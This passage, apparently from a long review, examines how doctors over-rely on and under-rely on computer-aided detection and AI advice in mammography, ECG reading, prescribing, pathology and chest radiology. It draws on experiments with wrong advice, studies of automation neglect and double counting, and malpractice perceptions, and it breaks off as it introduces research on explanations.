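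Lehman and colleagues (2015) had far more data from experienced users. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, they compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Lehman and colleagues did not find the increase in false alarms that Fenton had seen, but they found no benefit from CAD either.

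Among the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53). A radiologist who finds 87% of cancers without CAD would then find about 78% with it. The confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect might be very small.

Neither study assigned CAD at random. Facilities that buy it may differ from the rest in their patients, equipment or staff, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they recorded. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill, but the same radiologist may use CAD at one clinic and work without it at another that sees different women. Both studies give good reason to believe that CAD failed to improve screening on average. Without unaided readings of the same mammograms, however, they cannot show how many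 cancers readers missed because CAD had not marked them.

CAD did have one notable success. Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2008 that a single reader with CAD found nearly the same share of cancers as two readers without it. This result is about whether software can save a second reader's time, and it does not rule out some over-reliance by the reader who uses it.

### Electrocardiograms and prescriptions

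Electrocardiograph machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis beside the trace of the heartbeat. Bogun and colleagues (2004) studied 382 patients in whom the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In about a quarter of these patients, the doctor who had ordered the test did not correct the mistake, and 10% received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites this finding as a precedent. The study complements laboratory work because it examined real patients and real software errors, but some of the doctors might have made the same diagnosis without the printout.

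Tsai and colleagues (2003) included the control that Bogun's study lacked. They asked internal medicine residents, who were doctors in training and not heart specialists, to read electrocardiograms with and without the computer's interpretation. When the interpretation was wrong, the residents gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time if they saw it and 35% of the time if they did not. The printout therefore accounted for about half of the apparent deference, and the residents would have made the other errors anyway. Correct interpretations helped them, and their overall accuracy rose from 49% without the printouts to 55% with them.

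Doctors can also over-rely on prescribing software, which interrupts them with an alert when a medicine seems dangerous. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one harmful medicine, which in one case was potentially lethal. The software gave no alerts for three patients and a correct alert for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the harmful medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one.

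| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them in a drug reference, which was available on the same screen. The students still made fewer than half as many successful detections when the software failed. Under the earlier formula for a fallible tool, these alerts would still reduce harmful prescriptions if they were right more than about 41% of the time, because students missed so many without help. That figure doesn't count the safe medicines that patients would go without because of false alerts.

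Every missing alert was accompanied by a false one, which makes the omission figures harder to interpret. A student who had just removed one medicine might have assumed the problem was solved and checked the others less carefully. Software that gave no alert at all might have caused fewer misses. The students also had little experience of prescribing, and no patient could be harmed, so experienced doctors could behave quite differently.

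Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment by Goddard and colleagues (2014) in which general practitioners chose drugs for written cases before and after receiving advice. Wrong advice led a significant number to abandon correct answers. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, clinicians in an older study of a computerised diagnostic system gave up a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the students' much higher error rates, because it is a share of all cases, while the students' rates count only cases in which the software was wrong.

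### Is the cause too many tasks or difficult checks?

*Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) had earlier reviewed 74 studies from fields ranging from aviation to medicine. It estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The increase is relative, so someone who would err in 40 of 100 cases without advice would err in about 50 with wrong advice. In the later prescribing experiment, the corresponding increase in omission errors was 58%. The 26% figure is an average, and the effect varies widely between tasks. The review also found that most research still reported better overall performance with decision support.

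The review found conflicting evidence on how experience affects reliance. People who are confident in their own judgement rely less on a computer. But according to the account of the review in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, long familiarity with a system can also make clinicians doubt their instincts and accept its output.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from aviation and medicine and found automation bias even when people had a single task, as a radiologist does when reading a mammogram or a resident when reading an electrocardiogram. The bias typically appeared when people had to make a diagnosis and the computer's answer was complicated to verify. Research on cockpits had led many psychologists to believe that people over-rely on automation only when several tasks compete for their attention.

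Lyell and Coiera's explanation is that checking can itself take up the mental capacity that other tasks occupy in a cockpit. A pilot can check a warning about a gauge by reading the gauge, but a radiologist checking that an unmarked mammogram is normal has to search all of it and interpret whatever turns up, which is the whole original job. Several easy checks at once can be as demanding as one difficult check, so the explanation also covers multitasking. They acknowledged that the evidence was fragmented and that few studies had tested automation bias statistically against a control group.

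The prescribing experiment was partly a test of this idea but did not support it. The simpler cases had six pieces of information and three medicines to prescribe, while the complex ones had 17 pieces and eight medicines. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the harmful medicine in 79% of the simpler cases and 75% of the complex ones. However, without alerts they did about equally well on both kinds, so the complex cases may not have been hard enough to make a difference. Goddard's general practitioners did find some cases harder than others, but difficulty did not affect how often they switched to wrong advice.

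A further analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), found that fewer students opened the relevant drug reference when they had wrong alerts than when they had none, and that those who spent less of their time on the reference made more errors. The students who missed harmful medicines had also experienced a lower mental load than the others, so they probably did less checking and do not seem to have been overwhelmed by it. They may still have skipped the check because it took too much effort. In that case, a lighter workload alone would not help much, and the check itself would have to become easier.

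## Doctors given wrong answers by AI classifiers, 2021–2026

Older CAD programs only marked places on an image, but many newer programs are classifiers, which learn from large numbers of labelled examples to assign a case to a category. A classifier can name a disease, put a mammogram in a risk category or score how suspicious a spot looks from 0 to 100. A doctor can adopt that answer as it stands, even when it is wrong.

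The newer programs are also more accurate. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, says that AI can match human readers in many uses, especially breast cancer screening. Doctors therefore have better reason to accept its output than users of CAD had, and fewer chances to see it fail. The statement also notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether readers and AI will catch each other's errors.

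*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use an AI classifier in screening. It can replace one of two radiologists, sort the examinations by risk before anyone reads them, or advise a radiologist who is about to decide. The third involves the most interaction between radiologist and classifier, and most experiments that give doctors wrong AI answers imitate it.

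### The same advice labelled as AI or human

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors defer more to advice from AI than to the same advice from a colleague. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who had six years of experience on average. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and a short case history. Each case came with a proposed diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI model, CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. They described both sources as performing on a par with experts.

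Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong.

The radiologists followed wrong advice about 50% of the time, and the other doctors 62% of the time. Of the radiologists, 38 accepted both wrong diagnoses, 39 rejected both and 61 accepted one. Gaube and colleagues call doctors who accepted both "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about a quarter would accept both and another quarter would reject both by chance. The actual numbers are close to that, so the experiment is weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently easier to mislead.

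No doctor diagnosed the patients without advice, so some of these mistakes may not have been caused by the advice. The researchers had included cases to test known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart. The scoring was lenient, however, because rejecting a wrong suggested diagnosis counted as correct even if the doctor's own diagnosis was also wrong.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a larger difference in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

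| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but it made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most influenced by suggested categories that were too high, with a mean bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other groups.

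However, Diagnostic Imaging reported that the experiment did not include readings without AI, so the fall of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists does not measure the harm done by wrong advice alone. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

The measure was also strict, because a radiologist who chose the category next to the correct one was marked wrong, even though neighbouring categories sometimes lead to the same care. Categories 1 and 2, for instance, both normally mean that the woman returns for her next routine mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a source of hypotheses about harm, not a demonstration of it.

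### Missed cancers and false alarms from a commercial product

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a real product, made by Lunit. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then again with the AI system six weeks later. The system prompted readers wherever its suspicion score was at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the system missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

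On the 14 cancers that the system missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. On the 14 healthy women with false prompts, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. With the AI, the readers therefore made many more omission errors but fewer commission errors (false alarms), even when its prompts were false.

An AI's false prompts may reduce false alarms if their scores are low. On one normal mammogram described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, which showed three false prompts with scores of 35, 35 and 10. A reader who already suspected a spot may have found such a low score reassuring. In contrast, Bernstein and colleagues found that a sham AI's plain verdict of "abnormal"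 raised false alarms on chest X-rays.

The unaided round always came first, and the readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. That would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

Eye-tracking provides some evidence against this explanation. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, down from 0.47 without AI. On the AI's false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds, down from 0.56. A general change between the rounds should have affected all the cases, but *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI output did not change how readers fixated.

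Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort, but readers made only about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading. This seems unlikely to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone, unless the missing fixation was often the one that would have landed on the cancer. Some readers may instead have seen the cancer and dismissed it because it had no prompt, as readers may have done with CAD.

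*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reported that the experiment involved 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms. This change in gaze can help when the AI is right, but it could make a radiologist miss a cancer in an area the AI left unmarked.

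Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on missing fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts, but without increasing the number of prompts. Cases with more prompts took longer to read, with a median of 34 seconds for those with four or more and 25 seconds for those with none. Lowering the threshold to catch more cancers normally produces more prompts, so only a more accurate system could achieve both aims.

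The readers knew mammography well but had little experience using AI to read mammograms. With daily use, they might learn where the system is weak, or they might start checking it less.

### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professionals (25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician) to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too little tumour. Participants judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with a working AI program. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. About half of the program's predictions were highly accurate and the others had substantial errors, partly because some images came from collections it had not been trained on.

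With the AI, the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common genetic test. Participants who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), while those who had been wrong followed it to the correct side in 29.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have caused this kind of error. So the share of right judgements that participants abandoned after wrong advice must be higher. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the experiment, argues that counting only overturned judgements isolates automation bias from other biases. But that count can still include ordinary inconsistency,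 because a pathologist who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task unaided to show how often this happens.

Participants could usually make this error without fully accepting the AI's answer. On average, they gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Someone who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards good independent advice, so some of the 38 errors may have come from applying a sensible rule to a bad AI estimate.

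Participants overturned a correct judgement 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but the cases were so few and varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that participants relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The countdown only approximates the time pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from a backlog of cases.

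Participants who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. Those who were more confident with the AI relied on it more, though agreeing with it may have made them confident. The screen also showed explanations of the AI's estimates, which could have increased trust in it.

### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

In the experiments above, doctors had to recognise an error from the case itself. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also let participants see what happened to their patients. The researchers used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people who said they were physicians, and analysed results from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

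Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Both groups recovered at the same rates, so the classification was worthless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

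The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct answer to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
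| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the classification, which limited the evidence they could use to test it. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. They treated about 17 of the other 30, and their average rating of the drug's effectiveness for that group was almost exactly right. In the second experiment, however, they left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. About 13 of these would have recovered anyway, but the physicians rated the useless drug as moderately effective for that group.

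Some of this error may have had causes other than the AI. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover without it, and no group in the experiment worked without the classification. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were also close to 70 both times, which was the recovery rate with the drug, so some physicians may have reported how many treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug had helped. The clearest effect of the classification is the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for two groups of patients who responded identically. Nobody saw the same labels from a human source, so a colleague's classification might have had the same effect.

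Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease, and they did not say whether anyone had validated the system. Deferring becomes harder to defend as more outcomes contradict the AI. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes towards AI and how reliable they thought this system was did not predict how far they followed it. The researchers had earlier found the same among lay people.

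### Why the effects differ in size

The results of these experiments differ partly because the researchers expressed them in different ways. The table below converts four of them to shares of all assisted decisions. The conversion is approximate, particularly for the missed cancers, where it uses the median reader's results.

| Task and participants | AI or sham AI output that was wrong | Result when it was wrong | Share of all assisted decisions | Compared with unaided decisions? |
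|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 25% | 50% accepted it | 12% | no |
| Chest X-rays, other doctors | 25% | 62% accepted it | 16% | no |
| BI-RADS category, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 80% gave a wrong category | 24% | no |
| BI-RADS category, very experienced radiologists | 30% | 55% gave a wrong category | 16% | no |
| Cancers missed by the AI, screening readers | 47% | sensitivity fell 32 points | 7.5% | yes |
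| Tumour cells, mostly pathologists | about half | not comparable | 7% | yes |

The chest X-ray figures combine advice labelled as AI with advice labelled as human. A 32-point fall in sensitivity and a 7% rate of overturned judgements are about the same size on the common scale, although the first sounds much worse. The typical screening reader missed four or five more cancers among the 60 cases.

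The two experiments with the highest AI error rates found the smallest effects on this scale, possibly because doctors trusted those systems less. But they were also the only two that measured how doctors performed without AI. The larger figures include mistakes that doctors would have made anyway, so the comparison cannot show how much the error rate matters. A Milan experiment also gave readers deliberately wrong advice, which they followed in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

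How much harm a study finds also depends on which decision it records. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation in which residents saw wrong estimates of cancer risk. The estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS categories, but they worsened decisions about what to do next, so an experiment that recorded only the category would have missed most of the harm. Even when residents chose the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases.

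Finally, the tasks differ in how hard the AI's error is to check. As with CAD, a false prompt is easier to check than a missing one, and experience may help more with false prompts. When Kim and colleagues showed readers false prompts on brain scans, the very experienced readers answered "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 ratings with and without the AI. Moderately experienced readers gave that answer in 18 ratings without the AI and 14 with it, and the residents' ratings changed most. The British screening readers were also experienced, but they missed many more of the cancers that had no correct prompt.

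Such losses affect only the cases that the AI gets wrong. If an AI system missed 13 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 13 fell by 32 percentage points, the readers would miss about four more cancers. The system's correct prompts would have to help them find at least four or five more of the other 87 to offset this.

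## Evidence that specialists use correct AI advice too little

Correct AI advice can offset the harm from wrong advice only if doctors act on it, and experienced specialists often don't. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI.

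*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, reports how clinicians responded when an AI disagreed with them. Otology professors, senior residents and junior residents diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Professors accepted it least often, in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected it, they were right in 11 of 26 cases.

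Clinicians went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 13 of the disagreements, so wrongly rejecting the AI's advice was far more common than wrongly accepting it. But the clinicians had few chances to over-rely on the AI, because it was seldom wrong.

In a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists also relied little on AI overall, though they relied on it more when it was right. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, contrasts them with its own participants, mostly nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations.

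### Worse than the AI alone

Under-reliance also shows up when researchers compare the assisted person with the AI working alone. For any task scored as right or wrong:

assisted accuracy − AI accuracy = share of cases in which the person corrects the AI − share in which the person rejects right advice and ends up wrong

A person who follows wrong advice does no worse than the AI on that case, so over-reliance cannot make someone less accurate than the AI. If someone is less accurate, the difference must come from correct advice they did not use. The hypothetical professional who was 87.3% accurate with a 90% accurate tool corrected 45 of the tool's errors in 1,000 cases, but was wrong in 72 cases where the tool was right.

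People working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with participants including doctors, students and crowd workers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

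The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (*g* = −0.54), but better than either alone when the people were better (*g* = 0.46). In one set of experiments, crowd workers who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with an AI that was 73% accurate alone. At identifying birds, they went from 81% to 90% with an AI that was also 73% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this explanation.

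Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. In both analyses, the score for the better of the two is also slightly too high, because picking the higher of two measured scores tends to pick one that chance has raised.

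### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first circulated in 2023, revised in August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues examined why a specialist might gain nothing from a good AI. They studied 227 professional radiologists, most recruited through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals.

The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions:

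- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the AI's predictions
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results
- the X-ray, the predictions and the history

The AI, an algorithm from 2019, gave the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. One group assessed every patient under all four experimental setups, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. Another assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it, and the largest group saw each patient only once. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

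The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the correct answer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked. The best combination of their unaided judgements and the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

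The average combined gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. This last pattern may be partly due to chance, as may the harm to the six best readers in the CAD reanalysis. The comparison based on the AI's own prediction does not have that problem.

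Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian reader, who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. Such a reader can ignore a useless prediction, so seeing one should never make their decisions worse on average. Uncertain predictions did make the radiologists' decisions worse, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

### Too little weight and double counting

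The researchers described the radiologists' reasoning with a formula, which can be written in terms of odds (a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3):

odds with the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's score is among patients with the condition than among those without it. The Bayesian reader has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and calculates the strength among patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist, so that only information new to the radiologist counts.

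In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. The paper calls this automation neglect. When *b* is 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 only roughly doubles them.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Both assessments drew on the same X-ray, and the researchers had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray. If a shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI score that reflects the same shadow adds little, and giving that score full weight counts the shadow twice.

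Suppose two patients have the same AI score, which taken by itself is evidence of strength 16. A radiologist has put each patient's chance of disease at 25%, gives that judgement full weight and gives the AI's evidence a weight of a quarter:

| What the AI's score reflects | True strength of the new evidence | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faint shadow the radiologist had overlooked | 16 | 84% | 40% |
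| A shadow the radiologist had already considered | 1 (nothing new) | 25% | 40% |

The radiologist doubles the odds for both patients, from 1:3 to 2:3. That increase is much too small for the first patient and too large for the second. Participants in the experiment typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability is above one in three. By that standard, the second patient gets an unnecessary follow-up.

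Double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of it, and the AI estimates 30%. The radiologist may notice only that 30% is above the 10% average and, giving the AI the same quarter weight, raise the estimate to 58%. But if the AI usually gives much higher scores to similar shadows that turn out to be disease, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

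Giving the AI too little weight could not cause this harm by itself. A radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, so any decision that changed would change for the better. Agarwal and colleagues therefore needed the second mistake to explain the harm.

The researchers sorted the readings by whether the AI should help or harm, given double counting. In the quarter where it should help, the AI reduced the error by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. The error rose by 4.2 points in the 22.5% where the AI should do harm, and by 3.2 points in the rest, where theory allows either. These changes almost exactly cancel, which explains the flat average.

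The researchers had not registered this model in advance, and they sorted the readings partly by the radiologists' unaided estimates, which again lets chance affect the results. But they also tested a rival explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise an estimate and unwilling to lower one. This explanation fitted the data less well, and it cannot account for radiologists correctly lowering their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability. People gave the advice more weight if they believed the AI was more accurate.

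When radiologists behave this way, Agarwal and colleagues calculate, it is usually best to leave a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, radiologists would handle about half of the cases, mostly without the AI, if missing the condition were harmful enough. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence properly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI.

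### Differences between radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 radiologists in the same project. About 48% of them did better with the AI. Its effect ranged from about 1.3 points more error to 1.4 points less on a 100-point scale. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict who benefited.

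Skill did not reliably predict how much radiologists gained from AI either. Less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same patients, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used different patients for each measure. The AI's errors mattered much more, and its inaccurate predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

How well radiologists know their own ability may matter. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Martin, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), in which those with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. Such beliefs may be hard for specialists to form because, as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out, doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Attitudes towards AI may matter too. In 10 of 11 studies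 covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, clinicians' existing attitudes influenced how readily they accepted AI advice.

Radiologists also differ widely in how often they reject AI findings in everyday practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a hospital system that began using an AI tool to detect blood clots in the lungs in 2019. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, and others rejected almost none. Experience again made no clear difference. Some of the extreme rates are probably due to chance, since the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and the AI flagged roughly one in ten.

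Overall, the radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because they had no independent diagnosis for most patients. For the same reason, a high rejection rate does not prove under-reliance.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

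A doctor who rejects correct advice may also have to defend that decision in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026) asked 282 mock jurors to judge a hypothetical case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had detected. About 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes liability as a possible barrier to investment in medical AI.

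The comparison is between two ways of working, so by itself it does not measure the consequences of disagreeing with an AI. Other experiments come closer to measuring them. Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people hold radiologists more liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it than if there was no AI. They were more sympathetic when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Mock jurors reading about an invented case may behave differently from a real jury. AJMC (2026) also notes that a second reading might not reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

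Fear of a lawsuit could reduce some under-reliance by making radiologists slower to dismiss correct AI findings. It could equally make them follow up false alarms they would otherwise dismiss, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would.

### Both mistakes in the same person

The radiologist in the invented example treats the AI's advice the same way with both patients, but under-relies on it with one and over-relies on it with the next. This also helps reconcile these findings with the planted-error experiments, because someone who gives AI too little weight on average can still make a mistake by following it, particularly in borderline cases.

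It also means that telling people to trust AI more can backfire. If the radiologist in the example gave the AI's evidence full weight but kept double counting, their estimate would rise to 84% for both patients. That is correct for the first patient, but the estimate for the second should have stayed at 25%. An agent that reports several findings based on one measurement creates a similar risk of double counting.

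Making people more sceptical can also lead them to reject correct advice. Experienced pathologists' greater independence protects them from wrong advice, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that it may also lead them to underuse accurate advice. In the ear study, 96% of the accepted recommendations led to a correct diagnosis. If a warning had made clinicians reject 50 more of these at random, it would have put about 48 correct diagnoses at risk for a chance to avoid two wrong ones. The same warning would have helped if the AI had usually been wrong when it disagreed with the clinicians.

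## Explanations, order of display and withheld advice

A good remedy for over-reliance would help clinicians reject wrong advice specifically, whereas a general warning to be sceptical applies to all advice. Researchers have tried explaining each piece of advice, delaying it until the clinician has made a judgement, and hiding advice that is likely to be wrong.

### Explanations

If a tool shows how it reached its answer, a professional might notice when the reasoning is bad. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians can do so.

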